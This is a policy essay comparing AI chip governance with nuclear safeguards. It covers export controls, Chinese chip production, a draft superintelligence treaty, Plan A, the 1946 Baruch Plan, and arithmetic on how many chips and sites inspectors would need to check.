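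The third reason is that AI's strategic value increases with its quality, whereas even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat the country that has it. Horowitz and Kahn compare AI with engines and electricity, which become more valuable as they improve. They accept that a future superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, but consider this unproven.

Nuclear inspectors depend on thresholds. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. Nobody can name an equivalent number of chips. In *‘You don’t make Uncrustables’*, Gioino (2026) cites a CNBC report that a Chinese satellite company used 16 Nvidia A800 chips to train a model that identifies aircraft, ships and military targets from orbit. According to leaked Iranian records,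 which China's Foreign Ministry disputes, Iran bought one of the company's satellites and used it to watch American bases. The link between the model and Iran's attacks is indirect, but the model had obvious military uses and required far fewer chips than the 10,000 involved in the smallest serious violation in Baker's calculations.

The continuous value of computing power can also be an argument for controls. If no single chip is decisive, a regulator can tolerate some leakage, which a nuclear inspector cannot. Dwarkesh Patel argued to Huang that because any extra computing power helps, withholding chips from China would give American companies time to fix their software before Chinese models could attack it. Huang replied that China had already passed the threshold that worried Patel. This reply depends on there being a threshold, but Horowitz and Kahn think AI has none, so his grounds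 for rejecting the nuclear comparison don't fit well with theirs.

Horowitz and Kahn do not oppose export controls in principle. They think controls buy time, and that the important question is how to use it. They would model AI governance on bodies that manage widely available technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They think pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical work.

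### The need to sell to everyone

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, added an economic argument in March 2026 on TBPN, a live technology talk show. While discussing a dispute between Anthropic and the American Department of War, he wanted to explain why AI began in private companies, whereas nuclear technology began in a government programme.

His example was Intel in its early days. Co-founder Bob Noyce would sell chips to the government but refused to design chips for it. Government work came with guaranteed orders, but the government took the intellectual property and bought in small volumes. Noyce foresaw that chip companies would have to spend more and more before they sold anything, so they would need the largest possible market.

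Thompson thinks the same logic applies to AI on a far larger scale. Government contracts for this kind of technology come to a few billion dollars, while AI companies' capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. He said such spending is "only sustainable and viable if you're selling to everyone". By comparison, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion in total (over $30 billion in today's money), so one government could pay for it and keep the results to itself.

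If Thompson is right, limiting the number of customers also reduces the money available for the next generation of hardware. Governments that wanted to control AI chips as tightly as enriched uranium would have to replace that money or accept slower progress. Some supporters of control would welcome slower progress, but the companies and their investors would not.

However, selling AI to everyone is different from selling chips to everyone. Hardly any ChatGPT users own a data-centre chip, so AI companies can earn money from the whole economy while the hyperscalers keep most of the hardware. Thompson's argument is therefore stronger against restricting the use of AI than against registering the hardware. It would apply more directly to chips if ownership spread well beyond the hyperscalers.

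Thompson expects governments to intervene in the industry. If AI becomes as powerful as its developers predict, he thinks people in power will find it intolerable for a private executive to decide how it is used, and governments have the means to impose their will. The industry started with private funding, but that does not guarantee it will stay independent.

### Nvidia's answer to the atomic bomb

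Jensen Huang rejects the comparison that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew between selling advanced AI chips to China and selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*, Huang told students at Stanford that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs, and that he recommends them to his own children but does not recommend atomic bombs to anyone.

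The remark captures how ordinary GPUs are, but most of those owned by the billion people Huang counts are consumer products, which the main proposals would leave alone. Nvidia had sold roughly 10 million dedicated AI chips by the end of 2025, about one for every hundred of those people. Similarly, IAEA inspectors don't visit the hundreds of millions of homes with smoke detectors that contain a speck of radioactive americium. The more careful proposals compare chips to centrifuges or enriched uranium, so the differences between a chip and a bomb don't settle whether governments should track the chips in large data centres.

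Huang gave a better answer when Dwarkesh Patel asked in their interview about enriched uranium instead of bombs. He said that chips differ from uranium because China can make them, and that the case for restricting AI chips would apply equally to ordinary processors, memory or even electricity. Patel replied that the United States does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory. Both can cite actual policy, since American companies still sell plenty of memory and processors to China.

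Nvidia would make more money if governments accepted Huang's view. He told Patel that the company had lost its very large share of the Chinese market, and that any extra sales would benefit the American technology industry. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger thezvi warned that Huang was "doubtless talking his agenda and book". Huang's statements about Chinese production therefore need checking, although he knows the market better than most of his critics.

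Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, shortly after losing his job as Nvidia's chief executive and getting it back. Gioino reports that he told senators it is "nearly impossible" for a chip company to know its end users. According to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), he blamed leaks along the chain of server makers and other firms between Nvidia and the final buyer.

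This testimony is Huang's strongest statement in support of the critics' view because it concerns AI chips, not gaming cards. But it describes the trade as companies have arranged it. A uranium supplier knows where its product goes because governments require licences and records at each transfer. No law yet requires the same of everyone who handles an AI chip, so Huang's testimony cannot show how well such a law would work.

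### How long chip-making will stay concentrated

Horowitz and Kahn say the dominance of a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States is temporary. Huang goes further and says China already has plenty of chips. When Dwarkesh Patel asked how many Huawei had shipped, Huang answered "millions" and said this was far more than Anthropic had.

Huawei's own plans were smaller, at least for its best product. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* summarises a Bloomberg report that the company aimed to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, twice its expected 2025 output. Across the whole Ascend range, it hoped for up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chips, and each 910C contains two. These targets included dies already in stock and relied on internal estimates of how many would fail in production, according to more of the Bloomberg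 text in IEEE ComSoc.

Even if a 910C matched an H100, 600,000 of them would provide only about half the computing power that Anthropic was using in December 2025. Patel put the 910C at between a third and a half of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Huang's figure of millions could still be right if he was counting older and weaker chips, but that count would be a poor measure of how China compares with Anthropic.

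Chinese factories have two main problems, and the first is making the processors. Huawei relies on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, to make its Ascend dies with an improved 7-nanometre process. TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips with a 4-nanometre process, which is roughly two generations ahead, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. SMIC has newer processes, but the market research firm TrendForce estimates that their yield, the share of chips that work, is only around 20%. Most Chinese designers therefore use the older process and compete for the same wafers.

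Low yields waste much of that capacity. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but about four out of five chips fail to meet its standards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. TSMC's newest process has achieved yields above 60% in test runs. At a 20% yield, a factory needs three times as many wafers as at 60% to produce the same number of good chips of a given size.

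Analysts disagree about how quickly SMIC can expand. TrendForce sees little room for growth, because export controls restrict the equipment and spare parts SMIC can import. SMIC aims to produce 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 by 2027, according to the technology site The Decoder, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis. Even part of that output would be enough for millions of Ascend chips a year. Huawei is also building its own factories and has set up a company to make chipmaking tools.

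The second problem, memory, is the more serious one for now. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), identifies high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck. Epoch AI agrees, and it estimates that Huawei's 2026 output is far below Nvidia's even after allowing for stockpiled memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes. That answers Huang's claim that China has plenty of HBM2, an older, slower type of memory.

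Huang also replies that China can make up for weak chips by connecting more of them, because it has so much electricity. Huawei has done this with the CloudMatrix 384, a supercomputer built from 384 of its chips. In *The End of Jensen* (Thompson and Sharp, 2026), Thompson judges that nobody with a choice would prefer it to Nvidia's 72-chip rack, because it takes up far more space, uses far more power and is much less reliable. He still thinks cheap power might give China an insurmountable advantage once it can make leading chips. Until then, electricity helps only if China has more chips to connect and the memory each one needs.

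Horowitz and Kahn may well be right in the long run. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow as Chinese production grows through 2030. That would leave the current suppliers with a few years of strong control, which is short by nuclear standards. Governments founded the IAEA twelve years after the first atomic bombs and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature eleven years after that. A system of chip controls that took as long to negotiate would probably arrive after the concentration of supply it depended on had weakened.

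A successful Chinese industry would add a second group of factories, most of them run by SMIC and Huawei, rather than scatter chip-making across the world. The American-led group could no longer deny chips to China, but inspectors under an agreement that included China would still have only a small number of plants to monitor. Nuclear inspectors have managed to do their work in other countries even though Russia and China enrich their own uranium.

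### Learning from a comparison that fails

Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University thinks critics ask too much of the nuclear comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that many of the writers were not looking for an institution to copy. Some borrowed concepts such as deterrence to analyse rivalry between countries. Others used the plans of the 1940s to show that governments had once taken very ambitious ideas seriously.

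Hatz also says the differences can make the comparison useful, because it helps to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. For instance, researchers found that inspectors would struggle to verify software, which led several of them to focus on chips. On this view, Horowitz and Kahn use the comparison well, since they identify the conditions a supplier cartel needs and ask whether chips meet them.

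Hatz's reply justifies the comparison as a research method but not the proposal for an "IAEA for AI", and many of the works she reviewed also advise against copying any single institution. Her review may also make the method look more productive than it is, because she included only works that used a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations for AI, and researchers who thought the comparison pointless were unlikely to write one.

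Hatz's list of the differences scholars mention most often includes the leading role of private industry and, separately, AI's basis in software, but not the number of chips or the demand from ordinary consumers. Yet market differences can change the lesson of a nuclear case. One example is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946 and which would have given an international body control of uranium and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and scholars in Hatz's review warn that AI proposals could fail for the same reason. A similar plan for AI chips would also face the obstacle of private ownership. The American government could offer to hand over its nuclear plants because it owned them, but a government making the same offer for AI chips would first have to buy or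 seize the companies.

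## The view that the chip market should be changed until it can be controlled

Some people accept much of the critics' account of the chip market but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if AI chips are too numerous and scattered to govern like uranium, governments should change how companies make, sell and house chips until inspectors can keep track of them.

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. Its researchers think that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The United States and China would sit on an Executive Council,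 and a Coalition Technical Body would do roughly the IAEA's job.

Members would ban training new models with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which President Biden's order required a report. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist and call their numbers best guesses.

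### Large clusters in declared sites

Article II of the draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a task. One 72-chip Nvidia rack is over the limit, and so are three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building.

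The memory test makes the limit tighter than it looks. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them. Nvidia's H200 is no faster at arithmetic but has 141 gigabytes, so ten of them would exceed the limit. The draft also takes account of hardware designed for other uses that works well for AI, so a games studio with 41 of Nvidia's best gaming cards, at 32 gigabytes each, might have to declare them. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition of an AI chip to a later annex.

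They chose 16 partly by working out how long a cluster would need to break the training limit. They assumed that chips use 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, which for one H100 is about 10¹⁵ operations a second:

| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target date for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | just over a day | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
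| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | never |

Under Article V, each government would find the covered clusters on its territory and bring them into declared sites. It would give the Technical Body a register of their locations, types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and prior approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Most large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100e would have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

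The dates in the table come from an appendix and conflict with Article V, which allows 120 days for every covered cluster. The appendix is more realistic. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100.

Smaller sets of chips could stay in homes, offices and laboratories, provided their owners did not pool them, network them or rotate them between sites to avoid inspectors. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. The draft doesn't require them to register every such chip, because Scher and colleagues expect few to remain outside the registered clusters. This is the weakest part of the hardware rules. Someone with 15 chips at each of a thousand addresses would have 15,000, enough to reach the banned level within a day if the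 chips could train as efficiently as they would in one building. They can't do so today, and Article VIII would ban research into training methods that might let them.

### Inspectors on site and at the factory

Article VII provides for continuous monitoring of the declared sites. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and re-run some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they could not establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

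The Technical Body could also limit what the chips can do. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. A data centre with slow cables could therefore serve its customers but not train a new model. It is harder to check that a finished model isn't doing forbidden work, such as AI research. Scher and colleagues thought this difficulty acceptable because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to such research. That judgement has quickly become outdated. They also warned that monitoring would get harder the longer governments waited.

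Article VI would extend the monitoring to the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, and require each new AI chip to be tracked from the factory to a declared site. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the Executive Council could cap total production. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but they would need the Council's unanimous consent to buy chipmaking equipment, which stays useful far longer than a chip. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor equipment.

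The trade rules would extend well beyond AI chips, because members would also need authorisation to sell non-members any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better. Manufacturers introduced that process around 2011 and now use it to make cheap parts for cars, routers and household electronics. A country that did not join could therefore lose reliable access to much of modern electronics as well as to Nvidia's best products.

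Article VIII restricts research into better AI chips and better ways to make them. More efficient chips would need less electricity, which would make a secret data centre harder to find. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms for a similar reason. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued, in three years less than one H100 could do work that takes 16 today, and the limit in Article II would be useless.

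### Stopping faster parallel processors

A blunter proposal in online debates about AI risk is for governments to stop manufacturers from making faster SIMD processors, which apply a single instruction to many pieces of data at once. GPUs work largely in this way, and modern AI depends on them.

Supporters of the ban also want to control hardware because knowledge spreads too easily. They point out that the Manhattan Project spent less than a tenth of its budget on research and most of the rest on producing uranium and plutonium. Chipmaking likewise depends on hundreds of thousands of workers and on suppliers whose assets governments can seize. Supporters expect the ban to do little harm to other industries. They think most computers could keep improving with general-purpose processors. Apart from AI, they expect the main losers to be gamers and cryptocurrency miners.

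Such a ban would be easier to check than the treaty, since inspectors would only have to test new designs at a small number of factories. But it would limit only the speed of each chip, so a company that could not buy faster chips could buy more of the existing ones, and millions are already in circulation. Other industries would also lose more than supporters suggest. Nearly every laptop and phone processor contains SIMD circuits, and scientists use GPUs to model the weather and protein folding. Exempting consumer products would reduce that damage but leave another gap, because, as IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* notes, consumer GPUs could substitute for data-centre ones.

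### Leaving home computers alone, at first

Plan A, the proposed American-Chinese deal on tracking chips, is less restrictive. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, set it out in *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario it recommends in which the two countries delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary on Astral Codex Ten, the countries would take joint control of new chips and put nearly all chips, old and new, in data centres that each side could audit.

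Plan A would change where chips go but still let the market grow. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic critique, quotes an American limit of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, which is about 250 times the capacity the five largest chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

Astral Codex Ten defends the plan against readers who feared it would affect their own computers. Latency and limited memory make small chips much less useful in combination than their raw speed suggests. The largest successful training run across separate locations reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it used proper AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one such model would require linking 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, which even the Chinese government could not do in secret.

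Limits on home computing would become necessary only if consumer hardware production were on course to reach about twice its current level. At present growth rates that would happen in the mid-2030s, but an AI-driven boom could make it happen sooner. Governments could then cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, or require that new consumer chips be unable to train AI. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, though laptops might cost more.

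The weakness of this argument is that it mostly considers how much hardware exists, while the amount an attacker needs also changes. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after three years a model as good as today's best would need only 0.2–0.4% of today's phones and computers, even with no growth in consumer production. *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges this danger, mentions cheap ways to slow the trend, and treats the danger as one reason to finish the plan within a few decades.

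Some owners of powerful home computers object most to the redesigned chips. They doubt that a manufacturer can block AI without damaging graphics or monitoring what the owner does, because graphics and AI both rely on linear algebra. They also expect chipmakers to design products just below any legal limit, and regulators to respond by lowering it. Defenders reply that data-centre chips already differ measurably from gaming cards and that a generous margin would protect ordinary users. Nvidia tried a similar restriction in 2021, when it altered some gaming cards to mine cryptocurrency at about half speed, but by the following year miners had found ways to restore full speed.

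### What owners and users would lose

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. The treaty would let companies keep running existing models and allow exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. A hospital could keep the AI it has, and perhaps get a specialised replacement, but it would not benefit from better general models. How much that matters depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the loss.

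Astral Codex Ten expects Plan A's rules to raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent, while the price of computing power falls about 30% a year. That comparison wouldn't hold for the treaty, because Article VIII would restrict much of the research that makes computing cheaper.

Owners would keep legal title under both plans. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy some chips and offer cheap electricity to owners who move theirs voluntarily. The US Constitution would require the government to compensate owners for any chips it took. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, 20 million H100-equivalents would cost more than $600 billion, although older chips would be worth less. The draft contains no estimate of the total cost and no indication of who would pay when inspectors ordered a data centre to shut down.

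### Surveillance

Astral Codex Ten answers critics who call chip regulation a surveillance state by arguing that American rules for addictive medicines are similar. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and most people hardly notice, though patients do suffer shortages and missed prescriptions. The article also points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules for some chip sales to China that require chipmakers to vet their customers and have outside laboratories test the chips, and that few of the people alarmed by Plan A had objected to those rules.

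The comparison is fair for Nvidia and the hyperscalers but less convincing for the treaty, which would also require finding clusters of a few dozen chips. Scher and colleagues propose doing this through sting operations, monitoring of the black market and payments to people who hand chips in. They would also track the employment of some AI researchers. They reply that American nuclear plants and slaughterhouses already have government inspectors on site, and that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. Even if they are right that this is the greater danger, their plan would need far more policing of individuals than Plan A.

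### Chips outside the agreement

Like Belfield's agreement, both plans would make it more profitable to smuggle chips or build new factories. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. Neither plan relies on those controls alone, and both include China as a founder. Scher and colleagues would then make membership the only lawful way to own large clusters. A country that left would have to give up its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment during a 12-month notice period. Members could impose sanctions on countries that tried to build superintelligence anyway and, as a last resort, use sabotage or air strikes against them.

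Secret projects inside member countries are harder to prevent. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 300,000, about half of what SpaceXAI was using. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project with that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Plan A by AI 2040* expresses more concern, because the calculation relies on guesses about how much computing power such a project would need.

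The two plans respond differently to this risk. The AI Futures Project wants to use the delay within a decade or two, before cheating succeeds or the agreement collapses, as many arms treaties have. Scher and colleagues think making superintelligence safe could take much longer, so they would restrict research to keep the controls working for decades. Their approach gains more time only if governments can enforce the research restrictions, and compliance with those is harder to verify than the location of a data centre.

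### The plans for international ownership in 1946

The American government considered an even larger change to an industry in March 1946. A committee under Dean Acheson, the deputy head of the State Department, had asked a panel how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led the panel, and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, shaped much of its answer.

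The Acheson-Lilienthal report concluded that inspections would fail if countries kept dangerous plants of their own. Inspectors would have to judge what each plant was for, and governments would have strong reasons to mislead them. The panel proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run all the plants that could produce bomb material. Any such plant run by anyone else would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no government could gain a monopoly by seizing those on its own territory.

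Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning when they treat any undeclared cluster as a violation, whatever it computes. They don't go as far on ownership, since companies would keep their chips and inspectors would monitor the chips. The 1946 panel could go further because there were hardly any private owners or customers to oppose it. Private interests still had some influence. Bernard Baruch, the financier who turned the panel's report into the Baruch Plan that June, had a mining executive among his advisers and preferred controlling the mines to owning them outright.

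The panel also hoped that the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel, altering it so that countries could use it in reactors but not in bombs. Government scientists soon cautioned that this would only delay a determined country. To make Plan A's consumer chips that can't train AI, designers would have to solve a similar problem in products that millions of people own and can tamper with.

Baruch's plan failed mainly over who would give up power first. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working, while the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own work. Baruch also insisted that no country could veto punishment for a violation, which the Soviet government saw as handing the decision to a majority friendly to Washington. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and discuss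 controls afterwards. Baruch's plan won a committee vote in December, ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not pass the Security Council against a Soviet veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

The superintelligence treaty avoids some of these problems. Both powers would stop at the same time, and the United States would give up its lead instead of keeping it to the end. Each would also have a veto, which makes the treaty easier to sign but weaker. Special inspections of suspicious sites need the consent of the whole Executive Council, so either power could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies and, in the worst case, on force.

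*Plan A by AI 2040* says that Baruch's plan "wasn't hopelessly far from working". That seems generous, since Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The paper's concern about how long a real nuclear agreement took is more persuasive. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 22 years after Baruch's speech and left nuclear plants with their owners.

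## Whether inspectors could cover the chips and the sites

The Non-Proliferation Treaty left nuclear plants with their owners, so the IAEA has spent half a century checking sites it does not control. Its workload is a rough guide to what chip inspectors would face. Whether 20 million chips are too many to inspect depends mostly on how small a violation the inspectors have to catch.

### What nuclear inspectors do in a year

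In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and "locations outside facilities", places such as universities that hold small amounts of nuclear material. That is about 2.3 visits per site. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or four to five days per visit. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives similar totals for 2025, with nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states. The agency also ran nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 satellite images.

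The IAEA does all this with somewhat fewer than 300 inspectors and a regular safeguards budget of around €160 million a year, which pays for the inspections themselves. In *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), its safeguards department complains of a growing workload and strained budgets, and says it relies more and more on voluntary contributions to improve its equipment and methods.

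The average is 2.3 visits, but the number varies widely between sites. Under their agreements with the agency, countries accept that it will concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle that could readily yield bomb material and do as little as it can elsewhere. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a team of analysts lists the routes by which a country could obtain enough material for a weapon and estimates how long each would take. "Near-term" routes take two years or less, and "long-term" ones five years or more. Short routes get higher detection targets, as do those that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing. The team then chooses inspections and other measures that will meet the targets, often combining several aims in one visit.

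By mid-2025 the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 countries. Nearly all of them could expect the same number of visits as before or fewer.

The agency also aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month. It allows about a year for low-enriched reactor fuel, which a country would have to enrich much further.

Chip inspectors could similarly schedule visits by how quickly missing chips could be used for something forbidden. Under the assumptions used earlier for President Biden's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, 100,000 H100s would reach it in 39 days and 10,000 in a little over a year. Yearly visits would expose the smaller diversion just in time, but the larger one would require monthly visits. The draft superintelligence treaty sets its limit a hundred times lower, and 10,000 chips could reach that in about four days. Periodic visits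 would be too infrequent to catch this in time, so the treaty has to rely on permanent monitoring.

### How many sites there are

No public census counts the world's AI data centres by size. *Compute at Scale* (Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, 2023) estimated that there were about 500 data centres larger than 10 megawatts worldwide. A 10-megawatt site can power roughly 7,000 H100s. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, counted 1,136 large data centres run by hyperscale companies at the end of 2024, though many contained few AI chips. Commercial directories list more than 10,000 data centres of all kinds.

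The number of chips also puts a ceiling on the number of sites. If companies had sold 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, no more than 2,000 sites could have had 10,000 chips each. The table applies the IAEA's average of 2.3 visits a year to this ceiling and to those for smaller sites:

| Smallest site inspected | Most sites there could be | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 2,000 | 4,600 |
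| 1,000 chips | 20,000 | 46,000 |
| 100 chips | 200,000 | 460,000 |

The true numbers must be far lower, because the biggest sites use up much of the supply. The ceilings also rise every year as companies sell more chips.

A cautious plan would assume 10,000 sites. At 2.3 visits each, inspectors would make about 23,000 visits a year, nearly eight times as many as the IAEA makes. If each visit took as long as a nuclear one, the work would need a little over 2,000 inspectors and cost roughly €1.2 billion a year. An inspectorate of that size would be unusual for an international body, but governments could afford it. The American government already employs several thousand people to inspect meat and poultry plants, and €1.2 billion is less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its last financial year.

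Inspectors could not afford to visit every group of 100 chips, but Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that they may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. (Scher also led the work on the draft superintelligence treaty.) A company with nothing to hide would train a large model in a few big data centres, but a government breaking a treaty might spread the work over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. If inspectors ignored every site with fewer than 10,000 chips, the government could avoid inspection by keeping each site below that size. How small a site inspectors would need to monitor depends on how well developers learn to train across separate locations, which they have so far done only at a tiny fraction of the scale of a leading model.

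### How many chips to check

Inspectors at a site don't have to examine every chip. Suppose a country has declared N chips, of which d are missing, and inspectors check n chips chosen at random from the list. Each missing chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the check. The chance that all of them escape is therefore about

(1 − n/N)^d

The inspectors decide what risk of missing all of them they can accept, and call it b. Setting the expression equal to b and solving for n gives

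n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

This slightly overstates the work, because each missing chip that escapes takes up one of the unchecked places and leaves fewer for the next. Baker's formula, which appeared earlier, gives almost the same answers. With b at 5%, the rule requires:

| Missing chips (d) | Checks if 1 million are declared | Checks if 20 million are declared |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 6,000 |
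| 1,000 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| 100 | 29,500 | 590,000 |
| 16 | 171,000 | 3.4 million |

When the number of missing chips, d, is a small share of the number declared, N, inspectors need close to 3N/d checks. So if 1% of the chips are missing, about 300 checks are enough whether the country has one million chips or a hundred million. If the number missing is fixed, the number of checks grows in proportion to N, and the critics are right to that extent. But N is known to within a factor of two or so, whereas the proposals differ enormously over d. The draft superintelligence treaty is concerned with clusters of 16 chips, while the smallest serious violation in Baker's calculations used 10,000. With 20 million chips declared, finding 16 missing chips takes about 570 times as many checks as finding 10,000.

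The IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year, by Baker's count. An agency of similar size could therefore make enough checks to look for 1,000 missing chips among 20 million, but not enough to look for 100.

Travelling to the sites would probably cost more than checking the chips. If 20 million chips were spread equally across 2,000 data centres, a random sample of 6,000 would include about three from each site on average, and inspectors would have to visit about 1,900 sites to check them all. Once there, they could count whole racks with little extra effort.

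An owner who knew the inspection dates could move chips between two sites and have the same ones checked twice, so inspectors would need to arrive unannounced, visit related sites on the same day or seal the racks they had counted. Inspectors might also miss dummy chips, and if they recognized only half of the ones they examined, they would need about twice as many checks.

Honest mistakes cause more trouble. Chips break, and technicians swap them without updating the records. If one entry in a thousand were wrong for this kind of reason, a list of 20 million would contain 20,000 errors, twice as many as the 10,000 stolen chips the inspectors were looking for. Their sample of 6,000 would turn up about six innocent discrepancies and three real ones, and somebody would have to investigate all nine. If they were looking for 100 missing chips, the 590,000 checks would produce about 590 false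 alarms and three real losses. Careful owners could keep better records than this, but detecting smaller losses requires more accurate records.

### Chips that nobody declared

Random checks miss any chip that isn't on the list, a problem Baker's scheme already had to allow for. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute in China is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which is many times larger than the losses in most rows of the table.

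Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. For some countries, the IAEA concludes only that the declared nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. For others it reaches the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, which requires it to look for undeclared material and activities as well. Countries that want this conclusion have to accept an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency reached the broader conclusion for 75 countries in its report for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63 that had accepted the protocol. The agency has decades of practice and can use satellites, air and dust samples, and trade data, but it vouches that the list of nuclear material is complete in well under half of the countries it inspects.

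Chip inspectors would have no particles to sample, as nuclear inspectors do, but they could start from the factories. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from production onwards and making the search for secret data centres secondary, because the supply chain is narrow and a covert site may be hard to find. This would work well for chips made after the agreement. For the millions sold earlier, inspectors would have to use manufacturers' and distributors' records to work out where each one went. Huang's testimony about leaks between Nvidia and its final customers suggests they would find many gaps.

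An incomplete list therefore does more damage than a long one, which only calls for more checks.

### Checking what the chips did

A chip in its declared rack could still be training a forbidden model. Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, extended the sampling idea to this problem in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his design, the firmware on each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to show how it produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the supply chain so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips.

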